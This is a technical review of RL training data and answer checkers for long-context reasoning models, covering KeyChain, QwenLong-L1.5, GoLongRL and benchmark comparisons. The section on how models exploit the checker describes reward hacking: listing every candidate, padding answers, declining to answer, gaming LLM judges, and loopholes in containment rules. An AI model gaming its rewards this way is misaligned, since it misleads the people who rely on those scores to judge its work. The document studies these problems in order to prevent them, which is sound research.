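1. In the warm-up, the model trains on everything except KeyChain. Small models fail most KeyChain questions at first, so these would give GRPO little to learn from.
2. In the next stage, the KeyChain questions join the mix.
3. Before the last stage, the model tries each example eight times. The team drops the examples it solves every time and trains on the remaining 30–40%.

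For the 7B model (7 billion parameters), the stages lasted 42, 168 and 118 updates. The 14B model was strong enough to skip the warm-up. Training at 16,000 tokens limits the compute needed, and Wang and colleagues report that the gains carry over to inputs of 128,000 tokens.

### How much KeyChain adds

The team tested the models on five sets of document questions from LongBench v1. They also trained a second 7B model on ordinary multi-hop questions instead of the KeyChain ones, with the same number of examples and the same settings.

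| Test | 7B before | 7B, ordinary questions only | 7B with KeyChain | 14B before | 14B with KeyChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 69.5 | 80.3 | 83.1 | 74.0 | 82.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 50.5 | 84.7 | 91.1 | 60.5 | 93.3 |
| MuSiQue | 34.0 | 58.5 | 65.6 | 36.5 | 67.5 |
| NarrativeQA | 44.5 | 53.0 | 58.4 | 48.5 | 63.4 |
| Qasper | 46.0 | 54.5 | 63.6 | 46.0 | 64.5 |
| Average | 48.9 | 66.2 | 72.4 | 53.1 | 74.2 |

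The 7B model gained 23.5 points. Training on ordinary questions alone produced 17.3 of those points, so KeyChain accounts for the other 6.2, or about a quarter. Each test has 200 questions, so the standard error of the difference between two averages is about 2 points, and the choice of test questions is unlikely to explain the 6.2 points. But Wang and colleagues report only one training run of each kind, so the results don't show how much scores would vary between runs. They didn't run the comparison on the 14B model, so KeyChain's share of that model's 21.1-point gain is unknown.

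The choice of answer checker mattered about as much as KeyChain. Replacing the team's checker with other common ones lowered the 7B model's score by 3 to 7 points.

Ordinary questions probably helped so much partly because the starting models were not trained to reason at length. Their responses grew from about 200 tokens to 1,400 during training, according to the slides Wang and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. Some of the gain probably comes from learning to think before answering, which other training can also teach. A version of the 14B model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 scored 64.9 on the same five tests without any long-context reinforcement learning. The 7B version scored only 31.2, though, so learning to reason from short problems doesn't reliably help with long inputs.

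Models that already reason well have gained much less from similar data. *LongZero* (Wan and Chen, 2026) used LoongRL's pipeline to pad 5,120 HotpotQA questions to 16,000 tokens, apparently without the identifier chains. Training on them raised one Qwen3 model's average score on five benchmarks from 54.7 to 56.6 and another's from 44.6 to 45.0. Xu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on KeyChain questions and saw gains of 2 to 5 points. The benchmarks differ from LoongRL's, but the Qwen2.5 models' gains of 20 points or more seem to result from where those models started.

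The same caution applies to the comparison with larger models. LoongRL's 14B model scored within a point of OpenAI's o3-mini (74.5) and DeepSeek-R1 (74.9), both from early 2025, but three of the five tests come from the datasets that supplied its training questions. On the other two, NarrativeQA and Qasper, the 7B model gained about half as much as on those three.

### Plan, retrieve, reason, recheck

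Wang and colleagues attribute KeyChain's contribution to a method that emerged during training. The model plans by splitting the question into steps, retrieves a passage for each step, reasons from it, and rechecks the text when unsure. They say the model trained only on ordinary questions often starts without a plan and mixes retrieval with reasoning, which leads to more errors.

Their main evidence is a pair of transcripts for each of two problems. One question asks for the primary destination of the space missions that Gary L. Bennett worked on. Both models identify the missions as Voyager, Galileo and Ulysses. The KeyChain model finds that Ulysses was built to orbit the Sun, writes that it should check the other two missions, and gives the expected answer, "the Sun". The other model answers "Jupiter".

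The project page for *LoongRL* labels the steps of the first response as plan, retrieve, reason and recheck, but in the full transcript the recheck turns up passages about Mars landers and a probe at Saturn, which are unrelated to Voyager or Galileo. The model then recalls, without quoting any passage, that Voyager went to the outer planets and Galileo to Jupiter, but still picks the Sun. The other model arguably did better at retrieval, because it quotes a relevant passage for each of the three missions. Its only mistake is assigning Ulysses to Jupiter. The question is also poor because the three missions had different destinations.

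The other problem, from RULER, is to find every variable that holds the value 92018. The text sets one variable to that number, copies it to a second variable, and so on. Another chain does the same with a different number. The KeyChain model writes out every assignment and lists the five correct variables. The other model leaves one out and includes one from the wrong chain. This is a clear success for the KeyChain model, but the task is almost the same as KeyChain's own. The result shows that the model learned to follow chains, but it is little evidence of whether the model reasons differently about ordinary documents.

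Even typical transcripts could show only that the pattern and the higher scores occur together. Wang and colleagues don't report how often each model plans or rechecks, or whether responses that include these steps are more often correct. The pattern may not explain the higher scores, since SFT made similar behaviors more common in QwenLong-L1 without a matching rise in scores.

To show that the pattern is the cause, researchers would have to change it and hold everything else fixed. They could train a model to plan and recheck without any KeyChain questions, or stop the KeyChain model from rechecking. *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026) describes a control of this kind for a different method. One model trained on reasoning that included short summaries of intermediate results. For another, the researchers replaced the summaries with blanks of the same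 length to keep the amount of computation equal. Both models beat the baseline, but the one with real summaries gained more, so the extra computation can't explain the whole effect. A comparable test for LoongRL would need to separate the effect of planning from the effect of longer responses.

In their own slides, Wang and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation. Ordinary questions soon become too easy and the model stops improving, while KeyChain questions stay hard enough for it to keep learning.

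Hiding the question could help because GRPO produces no update when every rollout in a group earns the same reward. Suppose a model answers ordinary questions correctly 95% of the time. With eight rollouts per group, all eight succeed in about two-thirds of groups, so those groups produce no update. If the same questions are hidden behind three links, each of which the model follows correctly 90% of the time, its success rate falls to 0.95 × 0.9³ = 69%. Only about 5% of groups then have eight identical rewards, so the model keeps getting a training signal from nearly all of them.

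On this account, KeyChain could help without producing a new way of reasoning. The two explanations are compatible, since longer training on hard problems may produce the planning. The comparison with ordinary questions can't separate them, because it changes both format and difficulty. Length also differs slightly, as the longest KeyChain inputs have about 4,000 more tokens than the longest ordinary ones. A better control would make ordinary questions equally hard by other means, such as more steps or more misleading documents.

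### Is the skill too narrow?

Lv and colleagues object that training data built around following random identifiers through documents covers few kinds of task and is difficult in an artificial way. Nobody needs to trace such identifiers through a company's filings, for example. The model gets little direct practice at summarizing, ranking and combining information. They also warn that a model can learn to exploit regularities in text assembled from a template, such as the boundaries between documents, instead of learning to connect what the documents say.

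LoongRL's comparison addresses part of this objection. The KeyChain model beat the model trained on ordinary questions on all five tests, none of which contain identifiers. Its largest lead, 9.1 points, was on Qasper, which consists of questions about scientific papers and wasn't in the training data. If the model had learned only to trace identifiers, replacing half of the multi-hop questions with KeyChain should have lowered its scores on these tests or, at best, left them unchanged.

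But all five tests use questions with short answers, so they can't show whether the model got better at summarizing or ranking. The comparison also doesn't show that KeyChain is better than a more varied set of tasks, because the only alternative was more of the same multi-hop questions. Lv and colleagues didn't compare their own varied dataset with KeyChain, so their work doesn't settle this either.

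Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested the objection more directly in *A Decomposition Perspective to Long-context Reasoning for LLMs*. They rebuilt the KeyChain pipeline, generated 4,000 examples and trained a 32B reasoning model on them, which raised its average over six public benchmarks from 46.3 to 50.7. The same model reached 51.3 when trained instead on the QwenLong-L1 questions, which involve no identifiers, and 54.0 when trained on about 4,000 examples that Xiao and colleagues designed to exercise several separate skills.

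They also tested each skill separately. On plain retrieval, the KeyChain model scored about 78%, close to the 79.8% scored by the model trained on their own data. It trailed that model by 26.7 points on a test with misleading duplicates, where the same identifier marks different problems in different documents. On a logic test, it trailed by 41.8 points. It scored about 27% on that test, having started at 17.5%. A typical logic question asks the model to find the document that contains two particular identifiers and solve the problem attached to a third.

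This fits the claim that KeyChain mostly trains retrieval, but the gaps on the skill tests exaggerate the difference. Xiao and colleagues built those tests with the same method as their own training data, so only their model had been trained on the test format. On the public benchmarks, their model led by only 3.3 points.

Their own examples, mathematics problems marked with random strings and scattered through unrelated documents, are also at least as artificial as KeyChain. Training on them still improved scores on public benchmarks, so the lack of variety is a more serious concern than the artificial format. Wan and Chen may have seen the same problem when they trained a model only to reproduce passages from long conversations. Its average score fell from 54.7 to 53.9, but rose to 57.4 when they combined this task with twice as many multi-hop questions. The drop is small enough to be chance,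 and KeyChain is less narrow than pure retrieval because every example ends with a multi-hop question.

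## Broad mixtures of training tasks

Three teams have tried to solve the problem of variety by training on many kinds of task at once. The Tongyi Lab team described its dataset in *QwenLong-L1.5* in December 2025 but didn't release it. Lv and colleagues followed in May 2026, and Xu and colleagues in June. Each dataset has 14,000 to 23,000 examples, roughly nine to fourteen times QwenLong-L1's 1,591.

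### Questions from a knowledge graph

According to *QwenLong-L1.5*, human annotators struggle to write demanding questions about more than 32,000 tokens of text and to check the answers thoroughly. The Tongyi Lab team therefore used language models to generate questions from 82,175 documents totaling 9.2 billion tokens. The documents included code repositories, academic papers, company reports, novels, Wikipedia pages and simulated conversations.

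To create multi-hop questions, the pipeline builds a knowledge graph, a network in which the nodes are people, places or works and the links are relations between them. Language models extract the relations from the documents. The pipeline then follows links from node to node, favoring nodes from different documents, and a model turns the resulting path into a question. The pipeline also replaces some names with vaguer descriptions, such as "a prestigious science university in Beijing".

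One published training question begins with an English physician, born in Kent in the 1570s, who defended a mystical movement. The movement influenced a fraternal organization that promoted the views of an English philosopher, and the philosopher criticized a Swiss physician known as the "father of toxicology". The question asks which new medical practice the Swiss physician introduced. The answer is clinical diagnosis, and the links leading to it are, in order, Robert Fludd, the Rosicrucians, Freemasonry, Francis Bacon and Paracelsus.

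A model can skip the first four links in this question's path by searching for "father of toxicology", because the Wikipedia article on Paracelsus is among the documents and also calls him that. Another published question, about a video game series, has a path of ten links, but the question's first sentence is enough to identify the answer in three links. The number of links is therefore an unreliable measure of how much reasoning a question requires.

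### Answers from a database

If a numerical question requires figures from dozens of reports, even a strong language model may get the reference answer wrong. The Tongyi Lab team avoids this by computing the answer with SQL, the standard language for querying databases. *CorpusQA* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the same lab, describes the method in more detail and uses it to build the CorpusQA benchmark.

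One of their questions asks which companies have higher basic than diluted earnings per share. Basic earnings per share is profit divided by the number of existing shares. The diluted figure also counts shares that the company may have to issue later, for example to employees. With four companies and invented figures, the method works like this:

1. Three language models each read every company's report several times and extract the two figures. The pipeline keeps a value only if a clear majority of the readings agree, and drops the whole document if any value fails.
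2. The pipeline collects the values in one table:

| Company | Basic earnings per share | Diluted earnings per share |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 2.10 | 2.04 |
| Birch | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Cedar | 1.32 | 1.27 |
| Dogwood | −0.40 | −0.40 |

3. A language model translates the question into a query: `SELECT company_name FROM financials WHERE basic_eps > diluted_eps`.
4. The database runs the query and returns Alder and Cedar, which become the reference answer.
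5. The model in training receives the question and the four complete reports, but never sees the table.

That model has to find eight figures in four reports. With forty companies it would need eighty, and a single misread figure could make the list wrong. In harder questions, the figures depend on one another. For example, a model may have to find which universities, among those that admit fewer than half of their applicants, have graduation rates more than 15 percentage points above the group's average.

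Lu and colleagues describe the answers as 100% accurate, which is a little too strong. Human reviewers checked 1,000 extracted records in each of two subject areas. They initially agreed with the models on 94.1% of records in one area and 99.0% in the other, and a second review found the models correct in every disagreement. This is good evidence that the table is accurate, but a language model also writes the query, and a wrong query would answer a different question even if the table is accurate.

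In a pilot experiment, Lu and colleagues trained a 4B model for 25 updates on 480 questions of this kind. Its scores rose on CorpusQA and on two benchmarks with other formats, LongBench v2 and FRAMES. The CorpusQA gain is less informative because the test questions come from the same pipeline as the training questions. The same caution applies to QwenLong-L1.5's CorpusQA scores.

### Proposer, solver and verifier

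Some questions don't fit into a graph or a table. One of the training questions in *QwenLong-L1.5* asks why a character in a detective novel finds it far-fetched that two suspects conspired. Another asks for the exact dimensions of the data that a program will save under certain settings. To generate such questions, the team used language models in three roles:

1. A proposer reads a group of documents and writes a question with an answer.
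2. A solver tries to answer the question from the documents.
3. A verifier compares the two answers. If they match, the question enters the dataset.
4. The proposer sees the questions accepted so far, with instructions to write harder and different ones, and the loop starts again.

The loop filters out many wrong reference answers, but also any question that is too hard for the solver. It can keep a wrong answer if the proposer and solver make the same mistake. The SQL method has neither limitation, because how hard a question is for a language model doesn't affect the database.

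The team then discarded all questions that a model could answer without the document. It also added irrelevant documents to the input and discarded any question that the model then failed on every attempt. The second check removes questions whose answers no longer hold when other text is present. It probably also removes some sound questions that the model fails only because the input is long, although these would have taught the model little at first.

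These checks, together with filters for difficulty, duplicates and overlap with the test sets, cut the dataset from 42,700 examples to 14,100. The remaining inputs average 34,231 tokens, three times the average in QwenLong-L1's data, and the longest has 119,932 tokens.

### Eight datasets for three abilities

Xu and colleagues first chose the abilities they wanted to train (retrieval, combining evidence, and reasoning). They then built or adapted eight datasets to cover them, with inputs of up to 64,000 tokens.

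| Dataset | Ability | What the model has to do | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuzzyNeedle | Retrieval | Find a fact that shares no keywords with the question | 1,500 |
| MultiNeedle | Retrieval | Reproduce one of several similar conversations, chosen by order, as in MRCR | 1,500 |
| CrossEntity | Combining evidence | Compare people or things on a property that no document states | 3,521 |
| WebSearch | Combining evidence | Follow a chain of relations through web pages, among pages about similar people or things | 684 |
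| MultiQuery | Combining evidence | Answer every question hidden in the text, in order | 226 |
| KeyChain | Combining evidence | Trace identifiers to a hidden question and answer it | 654 |
| LongDocQA | Combining evidence | Answer existing questions about documents, with longer inputs | 3,422 |
| LongMath | Reasoning | Solve a math problem whose conditions lie scattered through a long text | 2,562 |

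FuzzyNeedle targets models' reliance on matching words. In one example, the question is "Who enjoys eating fish?" and the answer is in a sentence about Alice loving the texture of salmon. The word "fish" doesn't appear in that sentence, so the model has to use its knowledge that salmon is a fish. The text might also include sentences of the same form about Ben loving spinach or Carla loving carrots, which the model has to rule out by meaning. The pairs of general and specific terms come from Wikidata, a public database of facts.

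CrossEntity has questions such as which of several basketball players was youngest when he won his first championship. Suppose the first player was born in 1985 and won in 2008, the second was born in 1990 and won in 2012, and the third was born in 1979 and won in 2000. They were 23, 22 and 21, so the answer is the third player. Their pages give the years but not the ages, so the model can't copy the answer. It also has to check every player, because if it skips the third page, it will name the second player.

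Du and colleagues found that longer inputs harm reasoning even when the model retrieves everything it needs. LongMath responds to this finding. Hard math problems are plentiful but short, so Xu and colleagues have a language model rewrite each one as a story in at least five fragments. They then scatter the fragments through an unrelated document. A second model filters out rewritten problems it can't solve.

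An example much easier than the real problems has five fragments. One says that a ship carries fewer than 105 crates. Three others say that two crates are left over when the crew stacks them in threes, three when in fives, and two when in sevens. The fifth asks how many crates there are. The answer is 23, but a model that misses the fragment about sevens can't tell whether it is 8, 23, 38 or one of several other numbers.

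### Real documents and the cues in templates

Lv and colleagues also began with a list of abilities and collected 22,965 examples of nine task types. About 14,000 come from existing datasets. Most of the other 9,000 are questions that language models wrote about real books, research papers, biomedical articles and long conversations.

They prefer real documents because text assembled from a template can give the answer away. If a training input combines three short paragraphs of evidence with fifty long filler articles, a model could learn to look for short paragraphs. That strategy would earn rewards in training but be useless on a company's annual report, where the important footnote looks like all the others.

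When Xu and colleagues adapted the HotpotQA questions, they removed one cue of this kind by replacing the shortened paragraphs that came with the questions with the full Wikipedia articles. But they padded two other sets of questions with irrelevant text, which could leave a similar cue in place.

The argument is plausible, but Lv and colleagues don't test it by comparing real and assembled documents with everything else equal. Their own dataset also includes about 4,000 needle tests, which are built from templates. And training on Xiao and colleagues' artificial examples improved scores on public benchmarks, so the model learned something more useful than whatever cues those examples contained.

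The dataset is less varied than the number of task types suggests. Four types make up 92% of it: retrieving exact facts, answering multiple-choice questions, finding every item that fits a description, and calculating. Lv and colleagues criticize earlier data for neglecting summarization and ranking, but their own has only 120 examples of each. They trained their 4B model on 8,000 randomly chosen examples, which would include about 42 summarization and 42 ranking examples. They explain that suitable source material is scarce and that they put quality ahead of quantity.

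### The same models trained on different data

In the most useful comparison, Xu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on QwenLong-L1's questions, LoongRL's KeyChain data and their own mixture, using the same reinforcement learning setup each time. The last three columns show the change in each model's average score on seven benchmarks.

| Training data | Examples | Input length in tokens | 4B | 8B | 30B |
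|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwenLong-L1 | 1,591 | 11,000 on average, at most 60,000 | +1.7 | −0.9 | +2.2 |
| KeyChain | about 15,000 | about 16,000 | +4.6 | +2.2 | +2.8 |
| Broad mixture | 14,069 | up to 64,000 | +7.2 | +3.2 | +6.4 |

The mixture came first on all three models. Its lead over KeyChain on the 8B model is 1.0 points, which could easily be chance, but the leads of 2.7 and 3.7 points on the other two are less likely to be.

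The datasets also differ in size and input length, though. QwenLong-L1's dataset is about a ninth the size of each of the others. The two smaller models trained for 100 updates of 128 questions each, which is eight passes through QwenLong-L1's questions but not quite one through either of the other datasets. KeyChain matches the mixture in size, but its inputs are shorter.

The questions also differ in difficulty. Xu and colleagues filtered theirs with Qwen3-30B, one of the three models they then trained. Wang and colleagues used an older model, Qwen2.5-32B, so more of the KeyChain questions may be too easy for Qwen3 and produce no update. A fairer test of variety would filter all three datasets with the same model and match them in size and length.

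Results on individual benchmarks suggest that similarity between training and test tasks matters a lot. On DocFinQA, which contains questions about financial documents, training on QwenLong-L1's 1,591 examples, many of which involve calculations from financial reports, raised the 4B model's score by 8.3 points and the 30B model's by 10.3. The mixture of 14,069 more varied examples produced almost the same gains, 8.6 and 10.5 points.

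The mixture produced its largest gain on the 4B model, 12.6 points, on LongReason, the benchmark on which Xu and colleagues had modeled LongMath. Scores on GraphWalks, which resembles nothing in the mixture, changed by only +1.1, −1.3 and +1.8 points.

The best evidence that variety helps comes from AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents by the company Artificial Analysis. Training on the mixture raised the three models' scores by 10.5, 5.8 and 7.3 points, while training on QwenLong-L1's data lowered all three. KeyChain raised the two smaller models' scores but lowered the 30B model's score by 3.5 points.

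The ranking of the two older datasets may also depend on the model. When Xiao and colleagues trained a 32B model, QwenLong-L1's questions did as well as KeyChain. This may be because they used a smaller version of KeyChain. But their model had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, as had the models for which Wan and colleagues developed QwenLong-L1's questions, so those questions may suit it better than they suit Qwen3.

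Adding 1,000 KeyChain examples to Xiao and colleagues' own dataset raised the average from 54.0 to 54.5. They see this as a sign that the two complement each other, but the difference is too small to tell.

### GoLongRL against QwenLong-L1.5

Lv and colleagues compared their training data with QwenLong-L1.5's, using results from plain GRPO for both. With their data, a 4B model scored 6.1 points higher and a 30B model scored 2.6 points higher.

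| Benchmark | 4B, QwenLong-L1.5 data | 4B, GoLongRL data | 30B, QwenLong-L1.5 data | 30B, GoLongRL data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR | 40.9 | 67.5 | 66.9 | 81.6 |
| CorpusQA | 58.8 | 65.1 | 76.9 | 73.6 |
| Average of the other four | 59.2 | 60.1 | 64.9 | 65.9 |
| Average of all six | 56.1 | 62.2 | 67.2 | 69.8 |

MRCR accounts for most of the lead on the 4B model and nearly all of it on the 30B model. Without MRCR, the leads shrink to 2.0 and 0.1 points. On the 30B model, QwenLong-L1.5's data did better on CorpusQA, as expected, since the data and the test were made with the same pipeline.

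This comparison is also less controlled than Xu and colleagues'. Lv and colleagues took the QwenLong-L1.5 scores from the Tongyi Lab paper and didn't train on that data, since the lab hadn't released it. They sampled 16 rollouts per question, whereas the Tongyi Lab team sampled eight. For the same untrained 30B model, Lv and colleagues got an MRCR score of 41.6 and the Tongyi Lab team got 51.3, so this difference probably didn't inflate Lv and colleagues' lead.

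The dataset's history explains the result on MRCR. Lv and colleagues built it in three versions, tested a 4B model after each one and added examples where the model was weak. They trained on 8,000 random examples each time, so only the mix of tasks changed.

| Version | Examples available | Average of six benchmarks | MRCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | | 53.0 | 38.4 |
| 1 | 9,630 | 52.8 | 38.8 |
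| 2 | 17,729 | 55.0 | 40.7 |
| 3 | 22,965 | 62.2 | 67.5 |

Training on the first version did not improve the average score. After training on the second, the team saw that the MRCR score had barely changed, so they added multi-hop questions and tasks that require remembering earlier parts of the input. The MRCR score then rose by 26.8 points, which accounts for 4.5 of the 7.2 points gained on the overall average. Scores on the other five benchmarks rose by 3.2 points on average, so the additions also helped beyond MRCR.

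Lv and colleagues conclude that targeted additions are more efficient than general expansion. That seems right, but targeting the additions meant using the benchmarks to design the training data. They removed training questions that shared 13 consecutive words or word pieces with a test question, which guards against copied questions but doesn't prevent the tasks from being tailored to the test. A benchmark that wasn't used in the design would give a better estimate of the gain.

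### Leaving out one kind of task

If every part of a mixture matters, removing any one should lower the score. Xu and colleagues tested this by training the 4B model for 50 updates on each ability separately, on each pair and on all three together.

| Training data | Examples | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.4 |
| Retrieval | 3,000 | 55.8 |
| Combining evidence | 8,507 | 56.4 |
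| Reasoning | 2,562 | 56.9 |
| Everything except reasoning | 11,507 | 56.5 |
| Everything except retrieval | 11,069 | 56.0 |
| Everything except combining evidence | 5,562 | 57.5 |
| Everything | 14,069 | 57.6 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the three abilities are complementary and that the best result requires all of them, but their results don't really support this. Leaving out the tasks that require combining evidence, which make up 60% of the data, lowered the average by only 0.1 points. Training on those tasks and the reasoning data gave an average 0.9 points lower than training on the reasoning data alone. The seven runs lie within 1.8 points of each other, and with only one run of each kind, much of that difference could be chance.

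LongMath, the only reasoning dataset, produced 3.5 of the full mixture's 4.2 points by itself. Training for longer made more difference than the choice of tasks. Increasing the number of updates from 50 to 100 raised the full mixture's score by another 3.1 points, to 60.6. Variety may matter more in longer runs, when a model has learned what it can from one kind of task, but Xu and colleagues compared the subsets only at 50 updates.

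Xiao and colleagues found larger effects when they removed parts of their data. Without the examples that spread information over several documents, training lowered their 32B model's scores on LongBench v2 and on Loong, a test with questions about several documents at once. They call these examples a "foundational stabilizer". The examples made up only about an eighth of the training data, so it is surprising that training on the rest did harm. Repeating the run would help to rule out chance.

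This result may be compatible with Xu and colleagues' finding that they could leave out their tasks for combining evidence with almost no loss, because the two teams put similar tasks in different categories. One of Xiao and colleagues' multi-document examples splits a math problem into three parts and places them in three unrelated documents. This closely resembles LongMath, which Xu and colleagues count as reasoning, so both teams may have found that the same kind of task is especially valuable.

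Xiao and colleagues also trained their model on the published LongReason dataset, which, like LongMath, scatters the conditions of a problem through a long text, but the model's average score fell from 46.3 to 45.8. The format alone therefore doesn't explain LongMath's value. LongMath uses deliberately difficult problems, while LongReason's are short and may have been too easy for a 32B reasoning model to learn much from.

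## Scoring answers and balancing tasks

GRPO can compare rollouts only after a checker has scored each final answer. For a multiple-choice question, the checker compares two letters. Free-form questions about documents are harder to score because a correct answer can take many forms. In the filings example, "15%", "15 percent" and "roughly 15% growth" are all correct. A checker that accepts only "15%" would penalize sound reasoning that led to either of the other two answers, but a more lenient checker might also reward wrong answers.

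### Rules and judges

The strictest rule, exact match, gives 1 if the answer is identical to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Other rules count shared words and give partial credit. Word recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. F1 also lowers the score for extra words:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

A containment rule gives an answer a score of 1 if the reference appears anywhere in it. LoongRL, by Wang and colleagues, uses a two-way version that also gives 1 if the answer appears anywhere in the reference, so it accepts "Hallam & Sons" when the reference is "Hallam & Sons of Dunmore". The model must put its final answer in a box, and the rule applies only to the text in the box.

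If the reference answer is "1912", the rules score five possible answers as follows:

| Answer | Correct? | Exact match | Word recall | F1 | Containment | Two-way match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1912 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| in 1912 | yes | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| nineteen twelve | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1911, 1912 or 1913 | no | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

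Rule-based scoring rejects "nineteen twelve" when the reference answer is "1912", but a language model acting as judge should accept it. QwenLong-L1 combines exact match with such a judge. The judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, is given the question, the reference answer and the answer from the model being trained, and decides whether the two answers are equivalent. It is instructed not to solve the problem itself. The reward is the higher of the exact-match and judge scores.

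Taking the higher score can only make the checker more lenient, though Wan and colleagues say it balances the rule's precision against the judge's flexibility. A wrong answer that the judge accepts earns the full reward even if the rule rejects it, and the rule makes a difference only when the judge rejects an exact copy of the reference. Wan and colleagues didn't test either part alone. *QwenLong-L1.5* uses the same logic with a containment rule and a much larger judge, which it runs only when the rule rejects an answer.

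### Which checker trains the best model?

Wang and colleagues compared four checkers by training LoongRL's 7B model with each. The LLM judge among them was DeepSeek-V3, which is far larger than the judge in QwenLong-L1.

| Checker in training | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | NarrativeQA | Qasper | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way match | 83.1 | 91.1 | 65.6 | 58.4 | 63.6 | 72.4 |
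| Exact match | 82.7 | 91.3 | 66.3 | 51.0 | 54.9 | 69.2 |
| LLM judge | 80.0 | 87.6 | 60.0 | 52.3 | 54.5 | 65.2 |
| F1 | 79.5 | 86.4 | 58.0 | 46.6 | 55.0 | 65.1 |

The judge's average seems to be a mistake, since its five scores average 66.9. The order of the checkers stays the same.

The two-way rule beats exact match by 7.4 points on NarrativeQA and 8.7 on Qasper, but the two differ by at most 0.7 points on the other three tests. Those three come from the same datasets as the training questions, and their answers are mostly names, dates and other short phrases. Training with exact match may have taught the model to give short answers to every question, which would hurt it on questions that need longer ones.

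The scoring of the tests could also explain the lead. Wang and colleagues don't say how they matched test answers to references. If they used the two-way rule, a fragment of a long reference would count as correct, and a model trained with that rule could have learned to give fragments. String matching on the tests might also explain why the model trained with a judge did so poorly, because such a model can word its answers differently from the reference.

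They didn't test one-way containment either, so it is unclear how much the second direction adds. *R1-Searcher* (2025), which trains models to answer questions by searching for documents, found a different ranking, with F1 best, containment second and exact match worst.

F1 is useful because it can distinguish between rollouts when none is fully correct, but GRPO can exaggerate the differences. Suppose the reference is "Ada Lind", one rollout answers "Ada Holm" and the other seven share no words with the reference. The first rollout gets a reward of 0.5 and the others get 0. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the wrong answer "Ada Holm" gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a fully correct answer would get if the other seven scored 0.

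### How models exploit the checker

Reward hacking means raising the reward without getting better at the task. Word recall is vulnerable to it because it doesn't penalize extra words. Xu and colleagues use recall for most of their datasets but note that a model could exploit it on CrossEntity by listing every candidate. If asked which of three basketball players was youngest when he won his first championship, the model could name all three and score 1. They use DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge for CrossEntity, and also for LongMath, where recall would give no credit for "0.5" if the reference is "1/2".

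*ZeroSearch* (2025) reports a similar trick in practice, where a model trained with a reward the paper calls exact match wrote very long answers to improve its chances of including the right one. Strict exact match would give such answers 0, so the reward presumably checked whether the response contained the correct answer. *ZeroSearch* switched to F1, which lowers the score for every extra word.

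F1 also has problems as a reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose F1 reward held at 0.50 while its exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026), a model trained with F1 increasingly gave no answer. A missing answer scores 0, the same as a wrong one, so the model had no incentive to attempt an answer it was likely to get wrong. Deducting 0.1 for not answering and another 0.1 for not searching stopped the collapse.

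Bonuses for well-formed responses can also make training look better than it is. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compared an F1-only reward with one that gives well-formed wrong answers at least 0.1. In one set of runs, the bonus raised the highest training reward from 0.314 to 0.358, but the highest exact-match rate was 20.5% with the bonus and 21.9% without it. The difference in accuracy is small, but the higher reward didn't reflect more correct answers.

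Models can exploit judges in subtler ways. *MEMENTO* (2026), which trains models to take notes while working through long inputs, reports that models frequently hacked the judge in early experiments. The researchers now screen answers for hedging, ambiguity, special tokens and excessive length before rewarding them. They also evaluate the finished model with a different, larger judge, so that tricks learned against the training judge are less likely to inflate the results.

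Even occasional mistakes by a judge can affect training. Suppose the judge accepts one wrong answer in twenty. On a question the model can't solve, all eight rollouts should get a reward of 0 and produce no update. But in about a third of such groups, the judge will accept at least one answer, and a lone accepted answer gets an advantage of +2.65. QwenLong-L1 is particularly vulnerable because it uses a very small judge and reuses questions the model never solved in the second round of training.

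LoongRL's two-way rule avoids the judge but can accept wrong answers. Read literally, the formula accepts "1" for "1912" and "5%" for "15%", because each answer is part of the reference. It also accepts an empty box, since an empty string is part of every string, unless the code rules this out. Because the rule also accepts answers that contain the reference, a list of candidates passes if it includes the right one. Comparing whole words would rule out "1" and "5%" but would still accept "Sons" for "Hallam & Sons".

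Wang and colleagues say their rule mitigates reward hacking. They report no case of a model exploiting the rule, but also no test designed to detect this. GRPO can reinforce a trick only after it has appeared in a rollout, and a model that starts out giving ordinary answers may rarely put a single digit in the box. The results on LongBench v2 are reassuring, because the 7B model improved from 31.2 to 36.2 and the 14B model from 35.3 to 42.3 on multiple-choice questions, where fragments of an answer wouldn't help.

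If a model finds such a loophole, the reward can't correct it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) constructs a simple case in which the correct answer has twelve digits but the checker looks only at the last two. A response with only those two digits right earns as much as a fully correct one, so GRPO doesn't reinforce the correct one more strongly.

Lv and colleagues avoid some of these problems by choosing questions that are easy to check. They use exact match only for short reference answers, because longer ones are harder to match reliably, and they wrote many of their new questions as multiple choice. But a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. If all eight rollouts in each group are guesses, nine groups in ten will contain both right and wrong answers, and GRPO will reinforce whatever reasoning preceded a lucky guess.

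For other tasks, Lv and colleagues use scores that give partial credit. If a model has to put four events in order and swaps the middle two, exact match gives 0. They instead count the pairs in the right order, five out of six, and give 0.83. Their dataset uses nine scoring rules, including F1, a ranking score and a measure of overlap between summaries. These rules make each score more informative, but scores are hard to compare across tasks.

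### When tasks use different scales

GRPO can give a trivial difference in wording the same weight as the difference between a right answer and a wrong one. Suppose a task asks the model to reproduce a passage, as MRCR does, and scores the similarity between the two texts. Four good rollouts score 0.80, 0.80, 0.84 and 0.84, and the difference may come down to a few words. The mean is 0.82 and the standard deviation 0.02, so GRPO gives the first two an advantage of −1 and the last two +1. Two wrong and two correct rollouts on a right-or-wrong question would get the same advantages.

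Dr. GRPO, a variant of the algorithm, leaves out the division, so the advantages in the example become ±0.02 for the passage and ±0.5 for the right-or-wrong question. This solves the first problem, but tasks whose scores vary little now contribute almost nothing to training.

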